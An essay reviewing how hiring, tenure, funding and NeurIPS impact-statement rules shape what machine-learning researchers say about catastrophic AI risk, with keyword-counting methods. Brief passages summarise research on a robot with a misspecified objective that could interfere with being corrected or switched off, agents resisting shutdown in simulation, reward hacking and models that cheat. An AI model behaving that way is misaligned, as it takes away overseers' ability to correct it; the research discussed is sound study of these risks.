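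The comparison with deep learning favors alignment, because deep learning turned out to be a great success. Professors also rightly talk students out of many topics, and a student with about five years to produce a thesis has good reason to avoid problems that nobody knows how to measure. Krueger heard only the students' side, and those with supportive supervisors had less to complain about. He says the resistance faded once alignment methods proved useful for language models.

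For a first academic job, a committee drawn from across the department cuts a long list of applicants to a handful. Its members count papers at leading conferences, look at citations and read letters, and the finalists give a talk. Peer reviewers' preferences affect hiring as well, since a rejected paper adds little to a CV. Reputation could matter separately, because a committee member from another area may know a candidate only for believing that AI will kill everyone. A referee can also call a candidate's work "speculative" in a confidential letter.

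In the United States, a new professor typically comes up for tenure after about six years, and those who fail have to leave. The department asks senior researchers elsewhere for letters comparing the candidate with others at the same stage. Hobbhahn's impression was that senior academics, the group that writes these letters, dismissed AI safety faster than junior ones. Tenure makes a professor hard to fire, but it doesn't pay for students or computers, so grant reviewers keep some influence for the rest of the professor's career.

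### Academics who were open about it

Krueger is the best example of a researcher who named extinction as a risk and still had an academic career. He put "existential" in the title of a long research agenda in 2020, and his 2021 doctoral thesis, which he quotes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, refers to "technical work on reducing AI x-risk". He became a professor at Cambridge around that time and later moved to Montreal. But he also had conventional papers on deep learning and had studied under Bengio, so a less well-connected candidate might have had a harder time.

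Jacob Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley after co-writing *Concrete Problems*. His hiring shows that a department would hire someone known for AI safety, but the paper had set the extreme scenarios aside. Russell, Hinton and Bengio were eminent long before they warned the public about extinction, so their careers show little about what a junior researcher could say without hurting their prospects.

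Successful cases are also much easier to find than failures. A candidate rejected by forty departments rarely learns why, and may never have been competitive.

### Bengio on looking the other way

Bengio's account of his own slowness to take AI risk seriously is useful because he had no hiring committee to fear. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalled reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI. He understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

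He explains this by self-image. He had been in research since 1986 and had built his identity around contributing something good to society. Such a person finds it painful to think that their work may be greatly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. He does not mention hiring, tenure or grants. If he is right, job security removes only some of the pressure, because even the most independent researchers have a motive to disbelieve that their work is dangerous.

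Bengio also had ordinary reasons for his earlier view. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to change his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. This new evidence could explain much of his change of mind without any appeal to psychological motives, and he described his earlier motives only after his view had changed. He asks people on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. A researcher publicly known for warning about extinction would also find it painful to be wrong.

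His essay tells a story that helps explain why careful scientists may stay quiet. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio wants researchers to avoid claims they can't support and still act to prevent disasters, but hiring committees mostly see how careful researchers are about their claims.

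### What data would show a hiring penalty

Researchers could measure the penalty by sending professors invented job applications that are identical except for a paragraph about extinction risk from AI, and asking whom they would interview. Psychologists have used this design to study bias against women in science. However, no real job is at stake, and professors who guess the study's purpose may try to look fair.

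Real hiring records would be more convincing, but a study would need a lot of them. Suppose departments shortlist 10% of ordinary applicants and 7% of equally good ones who write about extinction. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.03² ≈ 1,350

applications in each group. The true number would be higher, because several applications from one person do not count as independent evidence. The study would also need to record who never applied. Many safety researchers prefer jobs at companies or nonprofits, so a shortage of openly worried junior professors would not by itself show that departments had turned them away.

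### Money for people who worry

Some funders reward concern about existential risk, which a hiring committee might hold against a candidate. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, mostly from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk. One grant, for work on detecting anomalies, went to Dietterich, who later criticized "AI-doomer" survey questions. The institute has since added doctoral fellowships in "AI existential safety", which give applicants good reason to mention extinction. The fellowships provide a $40,000 annual stipend at universities in the US, Britain and Canada.

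The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), in 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an informal guide for people seeking grants, puts the 2025 figure at $400 million, but its compiler describes many of the numbers as best guesses. The bulletin also estimates that Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, gave $10 million in 2025.

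Much of Coefficient Giving's money goes to organisations outside universities. Its biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, an independent laboratory, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. If researchers worried about AI risk leave universities for better-paid jobs elsewhere, the academics who remain could be less worried on average.

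Academics can get some of the money too. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation.

Governments also fund alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from an international group of public and private funders. By the first awards in February 2026, the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 projects. Reviewers judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's abilities.

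The winners include LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, and the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect behaviour. Established professors like these were evidently willing to put their names to alignment research. Steady support is less certain. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round, but a later notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* website says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

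A sceptic can fairly point out that concern about catastrophe now attracts funding. That doesn't explain the early worriers, such as Krueger, who was arguing about extinction in 2013, before most of this money existed. But for someone entering the field in 2026, saying that AI could kill everyone may help their career as much as it harms it, so saying it is weaker evidence of conviction than it was ten years ago.

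### Changing the project or changing the label

Researchers in other fields have long adjusted to funders. Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, who relied increasingly on outside grants as university budgets shrank. She found that they adapted the content of their research, which affected its quality and originality. Their strategies differed by country and between top scientists and the rest. Laudel thought her findings would apply to other fields that need expensive resources and have lost regular funding. Machine learning is expensive, but companies pay for much of it, so academics have an alternative to grants that physicists often lack.

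*Governing science*, Gläser and Laudel's (2016) review of research on science policy, describes some of researchers' adaptation to funding as only "window dressing". But it also finds that researchers move towards mainstream, applied and low-risk topics because they expect grant reviewers to prefer them. One study it reviews compared how Dutch and Canadian scientists responded to national priority programmes. The Dutch, who had more regular funding to fall back on, expanded their work in the priority areas, while many Canadians used the money to keep existing projects going. AI safety grants could have either effect, and a grant's title wouldn't show which. Gläser and Laudel stress that very little is known about how funding changes what scientists study.

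Scientists describe the pressure from funding as strong. Meirmans (2024), in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, held group sessions in 2018 with 57 Dutch and Swiss researchers in medicine, the natural sciences and the humanities. They typed their views anonymously, and 262 of the 317 comments she analysed were about funding shaping science. Participants complained that it encouraged predictable, fashionable and overpromising work, and that the emphasis on track records discouraged people from changing fields. The preference for predictable work counts against forecasts of existential catastrophe, although such forecasts may now benefit from being fashionable.

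### A call for proposals with two descriptions

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major funder of American academic computer science. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for a $20 million programme run jointly with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme and listed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

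That phrase does not appear in NSF's description of the research it wanted. Neither do "existential", "extinction", "catastrophe", "alignment" or "superintelligence". The examples of high-stakes settings are medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines. Several of the technical requests are nonetheless familiar from research agendas on existential risk:

| Wording in the NSF call | Related idea in existential-risk research |
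|---|---|
| "competently achieving unintended objectives" | Goal misgeneralization, as in the CoinRun experiment |
| "unknown unknowns" and "anomalous system behaviors" | Watching for early signs that an AI has gone rogue |
| "reverse-engineering" a model's "internal logic" | Finding hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss |
| "tail risks" and "extreme events" | Rare failures with very large consequences |

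The call also excludes projects that improve safety mainly by making a system better at its normal task. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for a similar separation in 2022 because they worried that research labelled as safety would speed up dangerous capabilities. An engineer could want the same rule simply to stop people relabelling their existing work as safety research.

Other conditions suited NSF's usual applicants. Every proposal had to state what safety meant for its system, list the assumptions under which the system would be safe, and explain how to test this. Applicants for grants above $800,000 also had to plan experiments on an actual system. A proposal to study an agent that resists being switched off in a simulation could have met these conditions, but a philosophical argument about superintelligence could not.

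The partnership was public. The donors' logos appeared at the top of the call, and grantees had to acknowledge their support. But the donors could only observe the review process, and NSF chose the winners, so applicants had little to gain from saying they feared extinction. The programme could fund work that Open Philanthropy thought would reduce existential risk, even if the applicants did not believe in that risk.

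NSF used still milder wording when it announced $10.9 million in awards, saying the research would help advances in AI go hand in hand with "user safety". Alur (2025), in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, names the safety of autonomous systems and robots as the catalyst for the programme. This may accurately describe what NSF's own staff and grantees cared about, as a joint programme can have more than one motive.

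Open Philanthropy was blunter in its own call in 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research begins with the prospect of human-level AI within a decade and the risk that such systems "could be misaligned". The budget was roughly $40 million over five months, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and even people who had barely thought about the topics could apply. An academic could plausibly have described the same interpretability project in NSF's terms in 2023 and in Open Philanthropy's in 2025.

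### "Safety", "security" and flagged words

From 2025, political pressure on vocabulary came from a new direction, as the UK and US governments dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, a change that *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) calls a rebrand. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Department of Commerce renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

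Krueger thinks the Trump administration and technology interests conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, and that this led to some of the rebranding. Despite its new name, the British institute still funds alignment research, and it gave out the grants Cummings describes under a programme with "AI Safety" in its name. The UK government also made an economic case for alignment when it launched the Alignment Project, saying that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to adopting AI and maintain Britain's "competitive edge".

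In the United States, the words most likely to put a grant at risk were those used in research on discrimination. In February 2025, after President Trump's orders against diversity programmes, American newspapers reported that NSF staff were checking grants against a list of terms. The list included "women", "disability", "underrepresented" and "bias", which is also a common technical term in machine learning. Two years earlier, in its call for safe AI research, NSF had listed the participation of women, people with disabilities and other underrepresented groups among the social benefits that applicants could offer. Researchers who had followed that guidance could now have their grants flagged. In April, NSF said it would no longer support research on misinformation that could be used to restrict Americans' speech, and it began cancelling grants.

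For years, discussing AI's present harms had been a respectable alternative to discussing extinction. By 2025, an American academic who studied algorithmic discrimination had a reason to call the work "reliability" instead, whatever they thought about existential risk.

Private money can reduce this kind of pressure. Gläser and Laudel report that American research on human embryonic stem cells declined after President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for it in 2001. The decline lasted until 2003, and the field then recovered, largely through international collaboration and elite universities with other sources of money. Researchers on catastrophic AI risk have wealthy donors to turn to if a government objects to their vocabulary, and probably more of them than researchers on algorithmic discrimination have.

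## What did authors say about catastrophic and long-term risk when NeurIPS made them discuss impact?

In 2020, NeurIPS made every author include a broader impact statement, a section on what the paper might mean for society. These statements are a large public record of what researchers say about the dangers of their work, whereas reviewers and hiring committees rarely explain in public what they held against someone. Very few of the statements seem to mention catastrophic risk. This is weaker evidence about the authors' beliefs than it looks, because most of them wrote a single paragraph, quickly, about their own paper and not about AI as a whole.

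### A compulsory section with little guidance

The organisers asked authors to consider "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", good and bad. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) explains that reviewers had to check whether authors had addressed these adequately. Reviewers could not reject a paper for its impact statement alone, but they could flag it for ethical concerns. Out of more than 9,000 submissions, 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

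People who answer a survey about AI risk or attend a safety workshop usually have some interest in the subject already. The NeurIPS rule also applied to people who worked on image recognition or the theory of optimisation and might never have written about society. Critch and Krueger had complained in the same year that computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their work could do, and the rule required thousands of them to do so. The impact section did not count towards the page limit, so authors did not have to cut a sentence about the far future to make room for results.

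However, the public record is incomplete because it includes statements only from accepted papers, about a fifth of the submissions. The statements also carry the authors' names.

Authors also had little help. The template suggested that they discuss who might gain or lose from the research, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method exploited biases in the data. Those with very theoretical papers could write that the section was not applicable. To give authors more help, seven researchers, including Allan Dafoe and Yarin Gal, published an unofficial guide. Ofer (2020) shared the news on LessWrong in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, and one reader there called the policy promising but worried about introducing it without guidance.

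### What the statements were about

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected and published the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest statements consisted of the words "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

About 10% of papers opted out of discussing impact. Ashurst and colleagues got this figure by counting any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and reading the 361 shorter ones themselves. Some were hard to classify, such as one whose author anticipated no new impacts "that are not well understood by now" because the paper dealt with a problem dating back to 1933. Opting out was most common in theory (25%) and optimisation (24%), and rare in applications (2%).

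Ashurst and colleagues also counted words, and found "privacy" 403 times, "robustness" 260 times and "safety" 202 times. Because a statement can repeat a word, these counts give only an upper limit on how many statements used it. At most 202 of the 1,898 statements, or 10.6%, used "safety". Many authors who used it were probably thinking of cars or hospitals, since "autonomous" and "medical" were both more common.

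For themes, someone has to read the statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of them and sorted the consequences that authors described into types. Their results fit the word counts fairly well:

| Type of impact | Share of the 300 statements | Related words among the 30 most common on societal impact, with uses in all 1,898 |
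|---|---|---|
| Bias | 24% | biases 334, bias 307, fairness 243 |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | robust 309, adversarial 296, robustness 260 |
| Privacy | 19% | privacy 403 |
| Environment | 10% | none |
| Interpretability | 10% | none |
| Labour | 6% | none |

None of their impact types is catastrophe, extinction or loss of human control.

It is harder to tell how far into the future authors looked. Some looked only at the near term, including one paper, mentioned by Ashurst and colleagues, that considered only impacts within about the next six months. The word "future" appears 398 times in the full set, but "future work" is a stock phrase in research papers, so the count is weak evidence of interest in the long term.

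### What a zero would mean

Nobody seems to have published a count of "existential", "catastrophic", "AGI" or "superintelligence" in the 2020 statements, although the dataset is public and the search would be quick. Ashurst and colleagues did list the 30 most common words they judged relevant to society, but the list gives only a loose limit. "Safety" came last with 202 occurrences, so each of the four missing terms presumably occurred no more often than that. One of these researchers worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so the group was almost certainly familiar with existential risk.

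The sample of 300 could give a tighter limit. Suppose that none of those statements mentioned extinction. If a share *p* of all statements did mention it, the chance of drawing 300 at random without finding one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a share of 1%, this is

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a true share above 1% would produce a zero less than one time in twenty. We could then be fairly confident that fewer than about 19 of the 1,898 papers mentioned extinction.

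However, a topic can be missing from the list of themes and still appear in a few statements. People who sort texts into themes look for ideas that recur, and even labour, the smallest type in the table, covered about 18 statements. If four authors had mentioned extinction, a reader could reasonably have put their statements under a broader heading or left them out. Four mentions in 300 would be consistent with a true share of between about 0.4% and 3.4%, or roughly 7 to 64 papers. The topic was clearly uncommon, but we can't tell from the published research whether a handful of authors raised it or several dozen did.

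Stanford HCI's *AI Broader Impact Statements* uses the 2020 statements to demonstrate LLooM, a tool that proposes themes for a collection of texts. The demonstration's themes are bias and fairness, security and attacks, environmental impact, and job displacement, which are similar to those human readers found. One of the sample statements, about a technique for making neural networks more accurate, warns that wrong predictions in healthcare and autonomous driving "can lead to catastrophic consequences". A search for "catastrophic" would count this statement, but a misdiagnosis or a car crash is not what Bostrom or Hendrycks would call a catastrophic risk, so anyone who does the search will have to read the results as well as count them.

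### Authors who came close

Some of the statements that raised larger dangers came from people who already worked on alignment. Turner, whose theorem about power appeared at the conference a year later, had a paper there in 2020 on agents that do their job without damaging their surroundings. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) gave the agent a second, randomly generated goal and penalised any action that changed how well the agent could pursue it. An agent that breaks something usually loses options for many different goals, so one arbitrary goal can stand in for the long list of things a designer doesn't want broken. In its default form, the method earned 98% as much reward as a standard one, with just over half the side effects.

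In their impact statement, they told developers to consider how reinforcement learning "might produce policies with catastrophic impact", and not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. They added that if the penalty reduced performance, developers might "cut corners" on safety to stay ahead of competitors. The argument about competition is common in writing on existential risk. The paper cites *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, and Turner had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk. But in the statement they did not mention extinction or say what kind of catastrophe they meant, and the only setting they named was robotics.

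Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reached a more alarming result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (preprint version, 2021), a paper at the same conference. They modelled a person who cares about many things and a robot whose objective lists only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot can eventually improve the listed things only by taking resources from the unlisted ones. They proved that, under certain conditions, the person can end up arbitrarily badly off. The person can prevent this by regularly updating the objective or switching the robot off, but only if the robot doesn't interfere.

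Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open their impact statement by warning that as AI becomes more capable, "the consequences of misspecified reward functions increase as well". This is close to the standard argument that people could lose control of AI, but their example is a recommendation algorithm that optimises for clicks. Readers worried about superintelligence could apply the warning to it, though nothing in the wording would give readers who find that idea silly a reason to object.

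Authors who wrote more about impact did not necessarily write more about catastrophe. Ashurst and colleagues single out the GPT-3 paper for its detailed treatment of misuse, fairness and energy use. One of its 31 authors, Dario Amodei, was also lead author on *Concrete Problems* and had thought hard about AI accidents. But misuse and bias were much more likely harms from GPT-3 than a takeover, and it was reasonable to focus on that model when asked about it.

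### Why so few authors mentioned it

Haste explains much of what the impact statements included and left out. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers online, 37 of whom had submitted to NeurIPS. The vast majority of those 37 had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another predicted that the statements would become a formality once authors could look at earlier papers for "inspiration". The survey was small and open to anyone, so it may have attracted people with a grievance, but its results fit the length of the statements. Someone who spends an hour writing a paragraph will mention one or two familiar concerns, and leaving out extinction doesn't mean they considered and rejected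 it.

The template probably influenced which concerns authors thought of. It included questions about bias in data and the consequences of failure, and the impacts authors discussed most were bias and reliability. Ashurst and colleagues noticed that some authors followed its four suggestions closely. But nearly a fifth of authors brought up privacy, which the template did not mention, so copying can't explain everything. By 2020 computer scientists knew how to write about privacy but not about catastrophic risk.

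Many authors also reasonably saw no connection between their paper and catastrophe. Arguments for existential risk are mostly about the direction of the whole field, to which a slightly faster training method contributes very little. A researcher could think that AI might well destroy humanity and still answer honestly that a new proof about clustering would make no difference. Abuhamad and Rheault found that some theorists considered their work so far from any application that discussing its impact was speculative. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% of those who took a side thought an AI-caused catastrophe plausible, but that question was about AI in general. Comparing that figure with how rarely impact statements mentioned catastrophe therefore doesn't show how many people were hiding their views.

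Prunkl and colleagues compare the NeurIPS requirement with one in nanoscience, where a British funder asked grant applicants to list any environmental, health, societal or other impacts their innovations might have. Very few addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future societal ones. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth". Some may have been avoiding nanoscience's embarrassing doomsday story, in which tiny machines copy themselves until they have consumed everything, but that would hardly explain why so few discussed pollution. Scientists asked to predict the effects of their own work apparently stick to what they know, even when no taboo discourages them from saying more.

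The remaining possible explanation is that authors feared looking unserious. Reviewers could not reject a paper for its impact statement alone, which should have reduced any fear of them. More than three-quarters of the submitters in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey believed that nobody had taken the statements into account at all. But almost 90% also found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements, and that might have led cautious authors to write something bland. Colleagues and future employers could read the published statements too. Turner and his co-authors used the phrase "catastrophic impact" in an accepted paper with no apparent harm, but a single case shows only that the phrase did not rule out acceptance.

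Stigma could have influenced the statements even if no author was afraid to mention catastrophic risk. When a subject has been disreputable for years, few people will know what to say about it when writing just before a deadline. But the statements would look much the same if most authors had never thought catastrophe was relevant, and the other explanations seem sufficient for most papers.

*SuperHF* (2023), a paper on training language models from human preferences, gives a different kind of answer in response to more direct questions. Its appendix includes a completed copy of Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet. The answers describe widely deployed systems that pursue easily measured goals at the expense of what people value, possibly with "sudden large-scale loss of life". That phrase comes almost word for word from one of the sheet's questions, much as talk of biased data in 2020 may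 have come from the template. People who choose to fill in such a form are also unusual, so their answers don't show how other NeurIPS authors would have replied.

### An optional discussion in 2021

After a year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and other matters. The new organisers said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One item asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. They could put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS gave them an extra page, which they could use for something else.

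Many authors stopped writing about impact. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. They checked a dozen of the remaining 1,566 by hand and found nothing the search had missed, but with so small a sample, up to about 22% of those papers could still have contained a discussion. Even at 22%, fewer than half of all papers would have discussed impact, compared with the 90% that made some attempt the year before.

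Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the statements closely. The new instructions concentrated on negative impacts, but 36% of the statements discussed positive ones. About 14% attributed possible harm to malicious users, who might make deepfakes or conduct surveillance. Only 26 statements proposed a way to reduce a harm, and the authors had carried it out in only five of them. Authors often passed responsibility to whoever would use the method, to their subfield, or to future work. Several argued that their paper shared the problems of its whole research area and added no new ones. Someone who thinks like this will not mention extinction in a paper, however worried they are, because they attribute any such danger to the field as a whole.

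Liu and colleagues mention two statements on larger risks. In one, the authors warned that their work could help people develop biochemical weapons. In the other, they discussed risks from misalignment between humans and AI, and suggested using data on human preferences to adjust and filter agents before deployment, for "better alignment with human values". That suggestion would also be useful to someone who only wanted a more cooperative video-game character. Liu and colleagues don't say how many statements like these there were.

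NeurIPS also published 96 ethics reviews from 2021, covering 50 papers. By then the conference could reject a paper on ethical grounds. The reviewers raised racial bias, privacy, surveillance, the environmental cost of large models, and the use of datasets that others had criticised. Liu and colleagues report no theme of catastrophic risk in these reviews either, so the reviewers, whose job was to look for neglected harms, raised much the same concerns as the authors.

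The reviewers recommended adding material in two-thirds of the reviews and removing it in only 6%, so they did not discourage authors from writing about harm. Liu and colleagues describe requests to remove material such as experiments on predicting attractiveness and a dataset with ethical problems, but none to remove speculation about the future. However, another 215 papers that went through ethics review were rejected, and their reviews are not public.

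### Standard answers

Jessica Hullman, who worked on both the 2020 and the 2021 analyses, recalled in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) that many authors had written "fairly vacuous statements". They used words like privacy and fairness but did not engage with existing research on them. She wanted authors to address such problems in the related work section, which they often write early enough to still change the project.

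ICML made it even easier to say very little. By 2024 it also required an impact statement, but it told authors that a long discussion was unnecessary if the consequences were already familiar from advances in machine learning. In such cases, they could use a supplied text saying that their goal was to advance the field and that the work had many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Many have copied this word for word. Researchers can use it whether they think AI might kill everyone or find the idea ridiculous, so it doesn't show which view they hold. Thaman's 2026 paper on models that cheat is more informative because it has its own statement, about safety and reliability.

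NeurIPS still uses a checklist. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a paper on fusion reactors, reproduces the current rules. The conference rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but an answer of "No" or "N/A" is not generally a reason for rejection. Authors must justify each answer in a sentence or two.

The checklist now includes the examples that authors lacked in 2020. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reprints them: disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, unfair decisions, privacy and security. The guidance also tells authors to consider harm from technology that works as intended, technology that gives wrong results, and misuse. Loss of control could fit under the first two, but it is not among the examples. If future studies find that authors mostly discuss surveillance and fairness, the checklist will be an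 obvious explanation.

Nobody seems to have repeated the earlier studies on these newer answers, but two papers from 2026 show how much they can differ. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "N/A" and explains that it discusses only positive impacts because its method is a tool for understanding neural networks. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, answers "Yes". It lists benefits such as scientific discovery, then mentions the risk of "accelerating autonomous systems without adequate oversight" and encourages developers to pay attention to safety and alignment. An author could now raise that concern in an ordinary benchmark paper, though this one does so in only part of a sentence and doesn't say what might happen if the oversight failed.

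## How has the vocabulary of catastrophic risk risen and fallen in machine learning papers?

Measuring a trend requires counting the same words in papers from many years, so one benchmark paper's half-sentence about inadequate oversight can't show one. Several groups have counted papers on AI safety, and most found rapid growth. But nobody seems to have published a yearly count of "existential risk", "extinction", "superintelligence", "catastrophic" or "loss of control" in machine learning papers, so people who say these words entered the field and then left it are relying mainly on memory.

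### How to count a word

To measure how often research papers use a term, a researcher first chooses which papers to search. Accepted papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are convenient because the conferences publish complete lists every year, but searching only these misses rejected papers, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts. The researcher then chooses which terms to look for and whether to search abstracts or full text. Finally, the researcher divides the number of papers that contain a term by the total number of papers from that year.

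Dividing by the total number of papers matters because the number that mention extinction can rise while their share falls. Suppose that 20 of a conference's 2,000 papers mention extinction in one year, and that 60 of its 12,000 papers do so some years later. The count has tripled, but the share has halved, from 1% to 0.5%, so a paper picked at random is half as likely to mention extinction.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 2,445 accepted papers at five leading AI conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic therefore needed about eight times as many papers in 2025 to keep the same share.

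Even the total number of papers at a conference depends on who is counting. For the 2025 meeting of ACL, a major conference on language processing, Khanbayov and Kurban list 4,547 main-track papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) lists 1,698, probably because only that paper leaves out the conference's secondary volumes. If sixty papers were about extinction, they would make up 1.3% of the larger total and 3.5% of the smaller one.

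The choice of search terms can make as much difference. Khanbayov and Kurban found about 595 papers in 2025 under the single label "reinforcement learning", but about 1,202 once they added variants such as offline and multi-agent reinforcement learning. Someone counting "existential risk" would have to decide whether to add "x-risk", "AI takeover" and "disempowerment". A list of terms taken from recent papers would also miss older ones such as "Friendly AI", and so understate how worried early authors were.

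Abstracts are easy to collect and similar in length, which makes years easier to compare, but authors often put their larger worries elsewhere. For example, Ngo and his co-authors left their account of how AI systems might gain power to an appendix. Searching the full text would catch such passages, but it would also return many irrelevant matches. A paper may list Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in its references without discussing it. Authors also print the NeurIPS checklist in their papers, so a word in the official guidance can appear in thousands of them. If appendices get longer over the years, almost any word will appear in more papers.

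### Words with other meanings

Most of the obvious search terms have other uses in technical papers:

| Term | Another meaning |
|---|---|
| Safety | Safe exploration, in which a program learns by trial and error without causing accidents |
| Alignment | Matching a sentence with its translation, or a caption with an image |
| Catastrophic | "Catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one |
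| Control | Control theory, the engineering of machines that correct their own course |
| Existential | In logic, describes a statement that at least one thing of some kind exists |

Catastrophic forgetting is a busy research topic, so a graph of how often papers use the word "catastrophic" would probably show little except how many people were working on that topic.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, has the best measurement of this problem. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences since 2020 and drew up 114 safety keywords, including "existential risk", "global catastrophic risk" and "loss of control". When they tested the list on 225 papers they had already labelled, it caught about 91% of the safety papers but also flagged 41% of the papers it should have ignored. They therefore had a language model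 check every paper that matched a safety or ethics keyword, which cut 11,831 matches to 6,442. Yearly matches for each keyword would have come close to the missing count, but they did not publish them.

People also find it hard to sort papers on alignment. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), three master's students in computational linguistics read the titles and abstracts of 790 papers and judged that 497 focused on alignment. They agreed with each other noticeably more after a practice round of 100 papers.

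The opposite mistake is to miss authors who stop using a word but still write about the topic. A search for "existential" would miss the CoinRun experiment, which is described as "goal misgeneralization", although the problem it illustrates came out of writing on existential risk.

Both kinds of error change from year to year, so they can distort the trend of a count as well as its level. Once researchers began using "alignment" to mean getting language models to follow instructions, more papers used the word without any connection to extinction. A count of "alignment" could therefore have climbed steeply even if nobody had become more worried.

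### Counts from 2015 to 2023

The early studies counted topics and defined safety very broadly. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three academic indexes for work published between 1985 and 2019 in eleven areas, from ethics and privacy to reward hacking. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. Research activity rose significantly from 2015, and work on explaining models' decisions contributed the most.

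Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely switch a system off) remained small topics. Juric and colleagues suggest that they may be missing partly because some organisations choose not to publish. MIRI, for example, had decided to keep most of its work private for security reasons. A term can therefore be rare in journals because the people who use it fear spreading dangerous ideas rather than looking silly.

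The study has two weaknesses as evidence of what the field worries about. First, Juric and colleagues report raw counts rather than shares of all AI papers, and they acknowledge that the growing number of places to publish could bias the result. Second, much of what they counted was ordinary machine learning. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees and fuzzy logic were among the most common techniques.

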